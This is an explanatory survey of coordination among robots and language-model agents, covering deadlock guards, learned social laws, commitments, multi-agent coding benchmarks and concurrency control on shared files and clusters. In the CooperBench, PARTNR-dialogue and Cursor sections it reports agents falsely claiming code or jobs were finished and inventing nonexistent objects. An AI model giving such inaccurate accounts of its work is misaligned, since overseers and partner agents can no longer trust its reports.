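Real vehicles don't follow their paths exactly. They stop for people, take longer than expected to pick up goods and report their positions late. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies warehouses with one-way aisles, where crossings divide the aisles into short segments that each hold at least two stopped vehicles. With two places per segment, eight vehicles can deadlock around a block if they fill all four segments around it and the first vehicle in each needs to enter the next.

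In OpenRing, a planner proposes routes and the order in which vehicles cross, and a small program called the guard checks every move. When a vehicle wants to go from segment s to segment s′, the guard does the following:

1. It refuses the move if s′ is full.
2. It allows the move if s′ would still have a free place afterwards.
3. Otherwise, it looks at which segment the first vehicle in s′ wants to enter next. If that one is full, it looks at what the first vehicle there wants, and so on.
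4. It refuses the move if this chain leads back to s′. It allows the move if the chain reaches an exit, a segment with room, or s, where the move itself frees a place.

The guard resembles the banker's algorithm, but it uses each vehicle's exact route instead of a maximum claim, so it avoids the banker's algorithm's unnecessary refusals. Lin and colleagues prove that, if each segment has at least two places, the guard refuses a move into a segment with room only when the vehicles could not all leave afterwards on their current routes. The guard applies the same kind of test when the planner proposes changing a route.

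Following the planned order too strictly can also stop traffic, even when every segment has room, because one crossing may be waiting for a vehicle that is stuck behind another vehicle waiting at a different crossing. OpenRing therefore drops a crossing's planned order if nothing has moved there for ten seconds.

Lin and colleagues simulated eight floor layouts. Three planners whose order was binding deadlocked in 80 of 126 runs, but in none of the 126 when the guard checked their moves. The table shows results for the two smaller grids, where "disturbed" means that 40% of vehicles stopped once for five to ten seconds and the system's information about the floor was half a second old.

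| Method | Vehicles out per minute | Disturbed | Deadlocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRing | 49 | 41 | 0 of 48 |
| The guard with fixed routes and no planner | 43 | 33 | 0 of 48 |
| The same kind of planner without the guard | 46 | 34 | 6 of 48 |
| First come, first served | 1 | 0 | 36 of 36 |

The guard therefore did not reduce overall performance in these tests, but it limits how much traffic a floor can carry. If a segment holds B vehicles and takes at least T seconds to cross, no method that keeps stopped vehicles out of the crossings can send more than B/T vehicles through it per second. For a segment with two places and a ten-second crossing time, that is 12 vehicles a minute. A method that relies on vehicles being on time can carry more traffic, but a vehicle that stops unexpectedly may then leave another stranded in a crossing. The guarantee assumes that vehicles never stop inside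 a crossing and that a central program approves moves one at a time.

### Rules that language-model agents draw from their failures

All these rules need a designer who knows the floor, the actions and what can go wrong. Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, have language-model agents write their own rules for working in pairs in simulated homes. The system works in stages:

1. Pairs of agents attempt many tasks, and the model explains in a few sentences why each failed attempt went wrong.
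2. The model condenses the explanations into at most five laws.
3. From the successful attempts, the model keeps those that fit the laws, and writes a reason for each action that refers to one law.
4. The researchers train the model further on these reasons and actions, and include the laws in its instructions from then on.

One failure occurred because an agent kept asking its partner to put objects on the table and never picked any up itself. The laws differ between models. Gemma-3-12B produced one requiring that only one agent handle an object at a time, and another requiring that prerequisite actions be done first. Other laws, such as checking the format of commands, have little to do with interference. Similarly, Kawabe and Takano's robots acquired their rule about moving out of the way after opening a door from a single failed plan.

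With Qwen3-14B, the agents completed 74% of the tasks on a large benchmark, while the best earlier method in which agents communicate completed 70%. Zhou and colleagues also tested variants of their method with the same model.

| Variant | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Five learned laws, with training | 74% |
| Hand-written laws, with training | 73% |
| Learned laws in the instructions, without training | 69% |
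| Training without laws | 67% |
| Three learned laws, with training | 68% |
| Ten learned laws, with training | 67% |

The main method scored 74%, 72% and 74% in three complete runs, so its one-point advantage over hand-written laws may be chance. Having laws and training on them mattered more than who wrote them. The agents did respond to the laws' wording. In one test, they chose to send a message in 92% of cases under their learned laws, but in 19% after the researchers replaced "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action".

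Unlike these laws, a social law forbids particular actions in particular states, so a program can search for a case in which everyone obeys it and someone still gets stuck. "Communicate only when necessary" is too vague to check this way, and Zhou and colleagues say that explicit laws don't guarantee safe behaviour by themselves. Their evidence for the laws is a higher completion rate, and they don't report how often the agents blocked each other. But they didn't have to describe the homes and actions formally first, a requirement that makes proofs impractical in many places where language-model agents work.

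Zhou and colleagues give "Wait for partner" as an example of a law. It works when only one agent follows it, but if both follow it at the same moment, neither moves. A planner like the one that checked the crossroads would find this case before anyone acted, if it had a formal version of the rule. LLawCo can correct the rule only after it has caused failures in training. LLawCo's tests all used two agents, while the worst case at the crossroads needs four.

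## Commitments between agents and whether they are kept

A social law applies to every agent all the time. It can require cooks to put tools back, but it doesn't settle whether Ana will finish with the mixer by three o'clock today, which Ben needs to know to plan his afternoon. Ana may plan to free the mixer at three, but she can change her plan whenever she finds a better one. A commitment is a promise to another agent, or to the team, to do something or refrain from it, so others can rely on it in their own plans.

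Ben's plan contains a causal link that starts in Ana's plan. She frees the mixer, and he needs it free to fit the dough hook. If Ana replans without knowing about the link, she may break it, and neither of them will notice until Ben reaches for the mixer. Once she has promised to free the mixer, the link also constrains how she replans.

### Promises and the rules for dropping them

Jennings (1993) argues in *Commitments and conventions* that all methods of coordination can be reduced to commitments and conventions. Conventions are the rules for when agents should reconsider a commitment and whom they must then tell.

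An agent that promises to act also commits the resources the action needs, such as time or a tool. Its commitments should therefore be compatible with each other. For example, Ana shouldn't promise the mixer to both Ben and Cleo for the same half hour. Commitments should also be consistent with the agent's beliefs, but those beliefs can turn out to be wrong, so a promise made in good faith can become impossible or pointless to keep.

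An agent that constantly reconsiders its promises does little work, but one that never reconsiders them may keep working towards something nobody wants. Jennings cites experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in which "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, did best, followed by "normal" agents and then "cautious" ones. Careful conventions became more useful when the environment changed quickly and unpredictably.

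Jennings gives a sample convention for agents that can't send many messages. Suppose Ana has promised to free the mixer by three. Ben can't knead his dough without it, so his task depends on the promise strongly. Cleo would like the mixer for whipping cream but could use a hand whisk, so hers depends on it weakly. Applied to Ana, the convention looks like this:

| What Ana comes to believe | What happens to the promise | Whom she tells |
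|---|---|---|
| The mixer is free | She has kept it, so it lapses | Ben and Cleo |
| She can't free the mixer by three | She drops it | Ben, and also Cleo if there aren't too many messages already |
| The dinner that needed the bread is off | She drops it | Ben, and also Cleo if there aren't too many messages already |

Suppose Ana's egg whites collapse at 2:40, so she will need the mixer until 3:20. Under the convention, she tells Ben at 2:40, and he can do another job first. Without it, she might finish late and leave him waiting from three o'clock. The sample convention doesn't require her to offer a new time, though a designer could add that rule.

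Ben therefore needs the convention as well as the promise. Jennings points out that an agent asking for a resource also wants to know when it is available, so the agent should ask for the resource under a convention that requires the other agent to tell it. The agents can negotiate the convention each time, or a designer can fix one for all of them, which amounts to a social law about promises.

When a whole team makes a promise, one member may learn that the goal has been reached before the others do, as when one agent finds the lost object they are all searching for. Under a definition by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, which Jennings discusses, a member who learns that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant may stop pursuing it, but must then try to make sure that everyone else knows. Strictly, the definition requires mutual belief, in which everyone believes it, believes that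 everyone else believes it, and so on without end. Agents can't reach that state if messages may go missing or arrive at uncertain times, so a practical convention can only require them to send the message.

The claim that all coordination reduces to commitments and conventions is so broad that it would be hard to refute. For example, a global order of resources can be described as every agent's promise never to request a resource numbered lower than one it holds, with a convention that never allows the promise to be dropped. It is more useful to separate the promise from the rule for dropping it, because a designer can then change one without the other. But this separation doesn't determine which promises the agents should make.

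### From relations between tasks to promises

*Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* (Decker and Lesser, 1995) describes Generalized Partial Global Planning (GPGP), a method in which agents make commitments based on how their tasks affect one another. Each agent has its own scheduler, which chooses its tasks and when to do them. A separate coordination module looks for relations between the agent's tasks and those of other agents, and responds with commitments that the scheduler treats as constraints.

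GPGP originally had two kinds of commitment. Do(T, q) is a promise to complete task T with a quality of at least q, and DL(T, q, t) is a promise to do so by time t. Both also oblige the agent to send the result to whoever it made the promise to. Decker and Li later added a third kind, DON'T, in *Coordinating Mutually Exclusive Resources using GPGP*. It is a promise not to use a resource during a certain time slot.

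| Relation between tasks | Kitchen example | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| One must come before the other | Ben needs Ana's stock for his soup | Ana promises the stock by a deadline |
| One makes the other faster or better | Ben chops faster if Ana has sharpened the knife | Ana promises a sharp knife by a deadline, but can drop this more easily |
| Either agent could do the task | One trip to the cellar is enough | One cook promises to go, and the other drops the task |
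| Both need the same exclusive resource | Ana and Ben both want the mixer at two | One gets the slot, and the other promises not to use the mixer then |

In the first two cases, the agent with the earlier task makes the promise without waiting for a request. It first adds the deadline to its own constraints to check whether its scheduler can meet the deadline. If so, it announces the promise, adding the time a message takes to the promised time. In one example, an agent that can finish by time 7 promises the result by time 8, because messages take one time unit. The other agent can then schedule its dependent task from time 8.

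When either of two agents could do a task, both may promise at the same moment to do it. Each therefore waits before starting for as long as a message takes to arrive. If both have promised, they apply the same rule, such as keeping the promise whose task has the smaller random identifier. If every message arrives, both reach the same answer without a second exchange of messages.

An agent may break a promise if the team gains more from its doing something else, but to judge this it must know what the promise is worth to the others. Suppose Ana values a promise at 50 points and would gain 60 by breaking it. She would break it on her own figures, but if Ben has built a plan on it that raises its worth to 100, GPGP lets him send her that figure, and she keeps the promise. An agent that breaks a promise looks for a substitute, such as a later deadline, and informs the others. Decker and Lesser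 report that one broken promise generally doesn't set off a chain of further changes, partly because agents break the least important promises first.

Tests on 300 small, randomly generated problems compared GPGP with two alternatives. Agents using GPGP achieved 85% of the quality of a central scheduler, which did better in 57% of cases and worse in 7%. The central scheduler was given a complete view of the problem, and its computing time grew too fast for larger problems. GPGP agents achieved 1.14 times the quality of agents that made no promises and only broadcast their results. The two had the same quality in 71% of cases, so the clearer gain was that GPGP agents seldom did the same task twice. The problems contained few tasks that had to wait for others. In a further test, the advantage of making promises grew as more of the tasks became necessary for success.

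### Promising not to use a resource

Decker and Li developed the DON'T commitment for hospitals, where the exclusive resource is the patient. In the hospital they modelled, each department planned its tests independently and sent an orderly to collect the patient at the scheduled time, without anyone checking whether the patient was already somewhere else.

In their method, a department that wants the patient sends the others a bid with a time slot and a priority. The priority of a test T is

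priority(T) = (Σ d(E) + Σ φ · d(F)) / d(T),

where d is a task's duration, E runs over the tasks that cannot start before T is finished, F runs over the tasks that T would shorten, and φ is the fraction of time saved. Short tests that many other tasks depend on therefore come first.

Suppose an X-ray takes two time slots, and a four-slot consultation can't start without it. Its priority is 4/2 = 2. Physiotherapy takes three slots and would halve the length of a three-slot assessment, so its priority is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Both departments want the patient from slot 2. All departments see the same bids and apply the same rule, so they agree, without a referee, to give the X-ray slots 2 and 3. The physiotherapists promise not to call for the patient during those slots. They reschedule and bid for slots 4 to 6. If the X-ray department later gives up its slots, it tells the other departments, which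 can then use them.

Only one bid wins each round, even if a lower-priority bid wouldn't overlap with it. If both could win, a department that narrowly lost might have to wait behind several less important tests. Because one bid always wins, at least one department can stop negotiating after each round and start its work.

In simulations, patients finished their tests sooner on average when departments made both these promises and deadline promises. The difference was statistically significant only when the tests had at least 80% of the possible relations between departments. With few relations, the old practice did about as well. Decker and Li suggest it may have suited an earlier period, when doctors ordered fewer and simpler tests.

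### Promises under uncertainty

A truck that has promised to carry a builder to a site may break down on the way. This is one of the scenarios in Komenda, Vokřínek and colleagues (2008), in *I–Globe*, a project in which simulated trucks, aircraft and builders hire one another to complete jobs. They start from a formal definition by Michael Wooldridge,

Commit(A, ψ, φ, λ), with λ = {(ρ₁, γ₁), …, (ρₖ, γₖ)}.

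Agent A commits to bringing about φ once condition ψ holds. The convention λ lists the conditions ρᵢ under which A may drop the commitment and, for each, the γᵢ that A must bring about first. In the mixer example, φ is "the mixer is free by three", ρ₁ is "Ana can't finish by three" and γ₁ is "Ben knows". Komenda and colleagues replace each of these exit rules with a full commitment that has its own convention. Ana might then commit to finding Ben another mixer, and tell him she can't finish by three only if she can't find one.

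They tested three ways out:

- Relaxation: the agent keeps the promise but moves its time, within limits agreed beforehand.
- Delegation: another agent takes over the promise.
- Full decommitment: the agent drops the promise, which frees its time for others.

Each simulated agent had 100 promises, scheduled back to back with no slack. Delays then struck at random, on average every 15,000 time units. If each delay lasts r units, the agent's workload as a multiple of its capacity is

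1 + r / (15,000 − r).

With r = 7,500 the load is 2, or 200%, so nobody could keep more than half of their promises. Without any way out, agents kept at most two out of 100 at any level of delay, because one late task made every later one late. At a load of 200%, the results were:

| Ways out that the agents had | Promises kept | Share of the possible maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | at most 15% | at most 30% |
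| Any two | at most 30% | at most 60% |
| Relax first, then delegate, then drop | 50% | 100% |

Agents that could drop promises generally kept more of them, because each one they dropped made room for the next. Relaxation alone worked perfectly while delays stayed within the agreed limits, but failed almost completely once delays exceeded them. At very high loads, delegating before relaxing saved more promises but gave less consistent results. Komenda and colleagues caution that dropping promises doesn't suit every setting, and the counts don't show how much a dropped promise would harm the agent relying on it.

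Another experiment compared relaxation with adding a safety margin. One provider had 1,000 ten-second tasks, and each breakdown took five seconds to repair. With a safety margin, the provider added the expected repair time to each task and promised an exact finishing time. With relaxation, it agreed on an interval within which the start and end could move. Both methods worked when breakdowns came at regular intervals. When the intervals varied moderately, the provider with the safety margin broke most of its promises, even if breakdowns were rarer than expected, because a margin based on the average delay doesn't cover several breakdowns close together. The provider with relaxation broke few. With highly irregular breakdowns, relaxation failed about half the time, even when the average breakdown rate was as expected.

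Ben can also protect himself by how he words his side of the agreement. If he waits for Ana's message that the mixer is free, he may stand idle, and if he books it for three o'clock, he may find it still in use. Komenda and colleagues recommend combining the two by booking a period in which the message should arrive.

### Two coding agents, two features

These systems assume that agents believe what they are told and mean what they promise. Language-model agents can make a promise in an ordinary sentence, so they can easily make one and not keep it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pairs of such agents work together on software.

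CooperBench has 652 tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. Each agent receives one feature to add and works on its own copy of the code. In one task, an agent makes saved images editable while the other adds backups to the same saving process. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message arrives at the recipient's next step. At the end, a program merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features, so the features are known to be compatible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the features edit the code in conflicting ways, so the agents have to coordinate.

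Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each agent adding one feature, succeeded in about 25% of tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. Part of this gap may arise because the single agent reads both feature descriptions, while each member of a pair reads only its own. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

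The researchers also ran the pairs without messages. Messages did not significantly change the success rate for any of the five models tested, although agents that could send messages spent up to 20% of their steps on them. But for four of the models, messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, in which both agents have changed the same lines. This result supports a causal claim because the researchers decided which pairs could exchange messages.

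Khatua and colleagues also found that 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict when an agent included a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% when no agent did. This is weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign agents to plan first, so the runs may have differed in other ways. The difference held in seven of eight groups of tasks with similar difficulty, so difficulty is unlikely to explain it. But models that tend to announce plans may also write tidier changes, and plans may be easier to state when the two features are easier to keep apart. Runs with conflicts also contained more questions relative to plans, and Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a symptom of trouble, not its cause. Plans could likewise be a sign that a run is going well. An experiment that told a random half of the pairs to plan first would test whether planning reduces conflicts.

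Early planning is still a plausible cause. In DPBench, several rounds of messages before acting prevented deadlock, and a plan in a first message similarly reaches the partner before either agent has written much code.

### Where to edit and what to build

Runs without merge conflicts also contained more exact references, averaging 32.6 mentions of line numbers compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. Agents that tell each other which lines they will change can avoid each other's edits. But two sets of changes can merge cleanly and still not work together. In one case, the agents agreed on line numbers and edit ranges but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the task failed. This is why messages could reduce conflicts without raising success.

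To find out what went wrong, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and gave each a main cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | One agent said where it would add some code, and the other carried on as if that code would not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported it done, but it was missing after the merge |
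| Poor communication | 26% | One agent asked which approach the other preferred and got no answer |

With only 50 cases, each percentage could be off by about 13 points, so even the ranking of the categories is uncertain. Sorting the cases also required judgement, since it can be hard to tell whether an agent forgot its promise or never understood what its partner was relying on.

The partner in the second example couldn't catch the false report because the promised code was in a copy it couldn't see. Khatua and colleagues therefore recommend checkable commitments, which include something the partner can inspect, such as the exact name and inputs of a function or the changed lines themselves. From a pasted function name, the partner learns what to call but not whether the function exists. Pasted code shows that the function exists, but only a test on the merged code can show that it works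 after merging.

In successful runs, agents sometimes divided a file by line numbers, confirmed each other's roles, or offered two fully specified plans so that the partner only had to pick one, all without being instructed to. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may make agents less willing to trust each other, because models learn to be wary of claims they can't verify, but an agent working on a separate copy has to accept some such claims from its partner. They haven't tested this explanation.

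Newer results show that better organisation can close much of the gap. In *Relic* (2026), published in September, a system for organising agent teams had each of two agents take charge of one feature. It succeeded on 371 of 469 CooperBench tasks (79.1%), compared with 277 (59.1%) for the best earlier results from two equal partners. These comparisons may also reflect differences between models, but the researchers ran a smaller test in which every system used Claude Opus 4.6:

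| Arrangement, 47 tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Two agents organised by Relic | 28 |
| One agent adding both features | 26 |
| Two agents with the benchmark's standard setup | 13 |

Even with a newer model, two agents in the standard setup still did half as well as one. Relic removed that penalty, but a difference of two tasks is too small to show that it made two agents better than one. *Claim Plane* (2026) goes further towards enforcing promises. It has coding agents declare what they intend to change, and software checks whether the declared changes can be made in parallel. The paper describes a test on 30 pairs of CooperBench features but leaves the results to a later publication.

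### Seeing a partner or guessing its next move

Agents may need fewer promises if they can see what the others are doing. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues tested this in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (October 2026) on 1,000 household tasks from the PARTNR benchmark. A simulated robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own copy of a language model, had to find and move objects, and sometimes clean them or switch them on. They couldn't send messages, so neither could promise anything.

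The researchers independently varied whether agents in the same room could see each other's actions (such as "picking apple"), whether agents automatically pooled what they knew about where objects were (though not their plans), and whether the instructions required each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The results for DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful of the four models, show the pattern.

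| What the agents had | Success | Success when predicting | Simulator steps | Steps when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own observations | 82.3% | 75.2% | 3,857 | 5,486 |
| Pooled object knowledge | 82.2% | 75.6% | 2,951 | 4,249 |
| Sight of the partner's activity | 83.6% | 78.4% | 3,112 | 3,927 |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 2,794 | 3,551 |

Pooling object knowledge saved time because agents no longer had to search for things their partner had already found. Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary moving of objects for all four models. For DeepSeek, it fell from 38.2% of effort to 28.1%. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with pooled knowledge alone, succeeding 54.3% of the time compared with 60.9%. Szlatincsán and colleagues think it couldn't tell why objects had moved, because the pooled information didn't include who had moved them.

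Prediction lowered success in 15 of 16 combinations of model and information, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. Each combination ran only once, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance. Success probably fell because agents left jobs undone, expecting the partner to do them. Prediction reduced unnecessary work in 11 of the 16 combinations, so the agents did leave jobs to each other, but sometimes the partner was not going to do them. Jennings gives a similar example with two robots. The first sees the second heading for exit 2 and chooses exit 1 to avoid it, but the second is only collecting something at exit 2 and also plans to leave by exit 1.

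The predictions were also poor. When only the partner's next action counted as correct, the best model got the type of action right about a third of the time. In a separate test, the two Llama models were wrong more than half the time even though they could see the whole house. In DPBench, by contrast, instructions to predict the neighbours' moves, along with advice to consider waiting, nearly eliminated deadlock, but in a house the job is left undone if an agent waits for a partner who has other plans.

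### When talking makes things worse

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, May 2026) tested pairs of agents on PARTNR tasks with and without dialogue. It measured how often the two agents chose exactly the same action on the same object when both were deciding what to do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did this 94.1% of the time in silence and 1.5% of the time when they could talk, but their success rate fell from 70.6% to 52.9% with dialogue. Dialogue also reduced both conflicts and success for Claude 3.5 Haiku (by 60 and 37 percentage points) and Mistral Large (by 41 and 5 points).

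The steps agents spent sending messages instead of working do not seem to explain the lower success. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür let agents send a message along with each action, without using up a step, success fell further, to 41.2%. The agents sent about three and a half times as many messages, many of them nearly identical status updates.

The content of the messages was a better explanation. Of the objects and places that the agents mentioned, 60% to 69% were ones neither had seen yet. Some of these may have been reasonable guesses about what they would find, but others didn't exist. An agent that believes a mention of something nonexistent adds it to its picture of the house and may plan around it. When the researchers left out mentions of unseen things, the conversations did bring the agents' knowledge closer together.

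In one run, the agents agreed they had finished a job they hadn't done, and they completed none of the task. Under a convention like the one Jennings describes, an agent that believes the team has reached its goal should tell the others, and they should all stop. That works only if the first agent is right, so language-model agents also need to check the claim before anyone stops. The agents in this study ran on models from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer false reports. But the same kind of error occurred in CooperBench, where an agent reported code as done and the code was missing.

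## Locks, retries and repair when agents change shared files and systems

In CooperBench, each agent had its own copy of the code. Many teams of software agents instead change the same files or a single running system, such as a company's web servers. These agents interfere with one another much as programs did in the 1960s, but they are harder to coordinate.

The main difference is that an agent reads a file, thinks for seconds or minutes, and then makes a change in a fraction of a second, so other agents have a long time to alter what it read. Agents also read widely. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them searching whole code libraries and listing everything on a server before deciding what matters. Because an agent finds out what it needs to change by reading, it can't declare its needs in advance, which the banker's algorithm requires.

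Whatever an agent has read stays unchanged in its context, the text the model works from. If a file changes afterwards, the agent keeps relying on the old version until it rereads the file or receives a message about the change.

### Stale reads, lost updates and serializable runs

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply two terms from database research to agents. In a stale read, an agent acts on something that has changed since the agent read it. Suppose Agent A reads a file and starts writing a program that calls a function in it. While A is working, Agent B renames the function. Both did their jobs correctly, but A's program now calls a function that doesn't exist. In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a file, change different parts and save the whole file. The second save erases the first agent's change, and neither agent sees an error.

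A stale read is a broken causal link. Agent B renames something after agent A has learned its name but before A takes the step that depends on it. A planning program can find such a threat by comparing both agents' plans, but here no such plans exist because each agent works out its next step as it goes.

Database researchers call a run serializable if its outcome is the same as if the agents had worked one at a time, in some order. Suppose x and y are both 8, one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. If the first agent goes first, the result is x = 4 and y = 2. If the second goes first, it is x = 2 and y = 4. But if both read before either writes, x and y both end up as 4, which neither order produces, even though the agents wrote to different variables.

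Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure of this kind on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version, and Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" for one of the three, geo, using whichever version geo was running. A canary is a trial copy that receives a small share of the real traffic before a full release.

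1. A lists the services and finds the three bad ones.
2. B reads geo's version, which is still the bad one.
3. B creates the canary with that version.
4. A repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad version, ready to receive traffic at the next release. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found the canary as a fourth bad service. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside its job. A more suspicious agent might have checked the canary's version, so Lyu and colleagues may go too far when they argue that no stronger model would have acted differently.

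### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, ran into these problems when it set hundreds of agents to work on one project. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes the company's first design, in which all the agents had equal roles. Each agent used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and record its progress, and had to lock the file before changing it.

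Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Others failed while holding it, asked for a lock they already had, or changed the file without locking it. Even when locking worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. In a later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin puts the figure at one to three agents and adds that more instructions about locks didn't help.

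The company then dropped the locks. Agents could read the file freely, but the system rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and sturdier. However, the agents made small, safe changes and none took charge of the hard problems, which is a sensible way for one agent to avoid conflict but stalls a project if they all do it. Lin attributes this behavior to the lack of hierarchy.

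Separating planners from workers worked better, though it took several attempts. In the first version, a planner wrote out the whole approach, and the slowest worker held everyone up. In the next, a single agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged changes, but it began to stop at random or declare the project finished when it wasn't. In the final design, a planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to sub-planners. Each worker takes one task, completes it on its own copy of the code, and reports to the planner that assigned it. Workers don't communicate with one another.

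This system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour while building a web browser. The company had tried an "integrator" agent that checked and merged all the work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because under that rule one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once and got in one another's way. Lin recommends accepting a small, steady number of errors and fixing them before a release.

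Cursor's accounts describe its own product and include no controlled comparisons. The company changed models and instructions as well as the division of roles, so it is hard to say how much the roles alone contributed. Accepting temporary errors works better for code that nobody is using yet than for a cluster that serves customers, where a faulty canary does harm as soon as it receives traffic.

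### Locking and retrying

Database systems have two standard ways to keep runs serializable. One is two-phase locking, in which a program takes a shared lock before reading an item and an exclusive lock before changing it. Several programs can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock prevents any other program from locking it. In the usual version, the program holds all its locks until it finishes.

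An agent can't safely release a lock straight after reading if it still relies on what it read. If B released its lock after reading geo's version, A could change the version before B finished the canary, and B would again be using an outdated version.

The locks therefore last as long as the agent's work, which may be minutes or hours. Deadlock is also common. If two agents have read the same file and both want to change it, each must wait for the other to release its shared lock before it can get an exclusive one. Taking locks in a fixed global order would prevent this only if agents knew at the start which ones they would need. To break the deadlock, a controller has to stop one agent and undo its changes. Databases have a built-in way to do this, but a change to a live system may already have had effects that the controller can't reverse.

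Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without waiting for locks. Each agent keeps its changes private until it finishes, and then the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If nothing has, the system publishes the changes. Otherwise it discards them and the agent starts again. This works well when conflicts are rare and restarts are quick. But restarting an agent throws away minutes of reasoning, and an agent that reads many files is likely to have to restart, because a change to any one of them is enough. An agent also can't keep its changes private if it has to see their effects on a live cluster before continuing.

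### Dividing the files

If no two agents change the same file, they can't overwrite each other's work. Lyu and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, instructs its agent teams to divide files this way. But agents often learn which files they need to change only after they have started.

Even a perfect division of files among agents prevents only lost updates. In the renamed-function example, each agent changed only its own file, and the program still broke. The agents in the canary case also kept their changes separate, because A changed existing services while B only created a new one. Dividing the files restricts only what agents write, and both failures came from what they had read.

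### Separate copies, merged later

Agents can also work on separate copies and merge them afterwards, as programmers do with the version-control program Git. No agent has to wait for another or sees its half-finished work. But Git compares only lines of text, so, as in CooperBench, it can accept changes that don't work together, such as the renamed function. A person or a model can review the merged code, but Lyu and colleagues point out that the reviewer has to work out from the code alone what each agent was trying to do. A live cluster or a company's working database usually can't be copied and merged.

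Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested separate copies in a system called CAID:

1. A manager agent works out which parts of the project depend on which others.
2. It assigns parts to "engineer" agents, but only when everything those parts depend on is finished and merged.
3. Each engineer works in its own copy, runs the relevant tests and submits the result.
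4. The manager merges the result into the main version. If there is a conflict, the engineer who submitted the change fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again.

One benchmark, PaperBench, asks agents to reproduce the main contributions of a research paper in code, and a language model grades the result. The other, Commit0-Lite, asks them to write the missing parts of 16 Python libraries and counts the tests that pass. In the shared-workspace condition, the engineers worked on one copy, and the manager gave them separate files and warned them not to interfere with each other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

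| Arrangement | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several engineers, shared workspace | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several engineers, separate copies | 63.3% | 59.1% |

Separate copies gave the best average result on both benchmarks. The shared workspace was slightly worse than one agent on PaperBench and slightly better on Commit0-Lite. Geng and Neubig think this is because the libraries in Commit0-Lite come with a clear file structure, which makes it easier for the manager to divide the work, while the research papers in PaperBench don't. CAID beat the single agent on 13 of the 20 papers and did worse on seven.

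CAID's teams didn't save time. On PaperBench, CAID took about 15% longer than one agent and cost twice as much. On Commit0-Lite, it took more than twice as long and cost four times as much. The engineers worked in parallel, but merging and testing happened one change at a time. Giving the single agent more steps didn't help much, so the extra spending produced results that one agent couldn't reach by working longer.

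Larger teams didn't always do better. On one library, four engineers with separate files passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the manager gave several engineers different functions in the same file, and the pass rate fell to 44.3%, below the 77.9% that one agent reached. Yang and colleagues suggest locking functions instead of whole files so that more agents can work at once. The eight-engineer result comes from a single run, but it suggests that functions in one file may depend on each other too closely for agents to edit them at the same time.

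### Notices instead of locks

Locking and optimistic control treat every conflict as serious because an ordinary program can't tell whether a change matters to its work, though a language model often can. If one agent has read a file and another then adds a line to a log at the end of it, the first agent's work is probably still sound. If the change does matter, the first agent may have to redo only a few steps. Lyu and colleagues used this idea to build CoAgent, a program released in June 2026 that handles every read and write the agents make.

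Each tool the agents use declares what it reads and what it changes. Before making a change, it also prepares an inverse, such as saving the old settings so that it can restore them. The system then works as follows:

1. At launch, it puts the agents in a fixed order. The final result has to match what they would have produced by working one at a time in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, it sees its own changes and those of agents earlier in the order, but not those of later agents. The system supplies the right version from a saved copy or a recorded result, or by temporarily undoing later agents' changes.
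3. When an agent writes something, the change takes effect immediately.
4. If a later agent has already read what an earlier agent now changes, the system sends the later agent a notice with the new value. Before its next action, the later agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the steps that depended on the old value.
5. If an earlier agent's write arrives after a later agent's write to the same thing, the system puts them in the right order itself. It undoes the later write, makes the earlier one and then makes the later one again. If the later write would replace the value entirely, the system only records the earlier one.
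6. A change that nobody can undo, such as a payment or an email to a customer, waits until all earlier agents have finished.

The run is over when every agent has finished and has dealt with all its notices.

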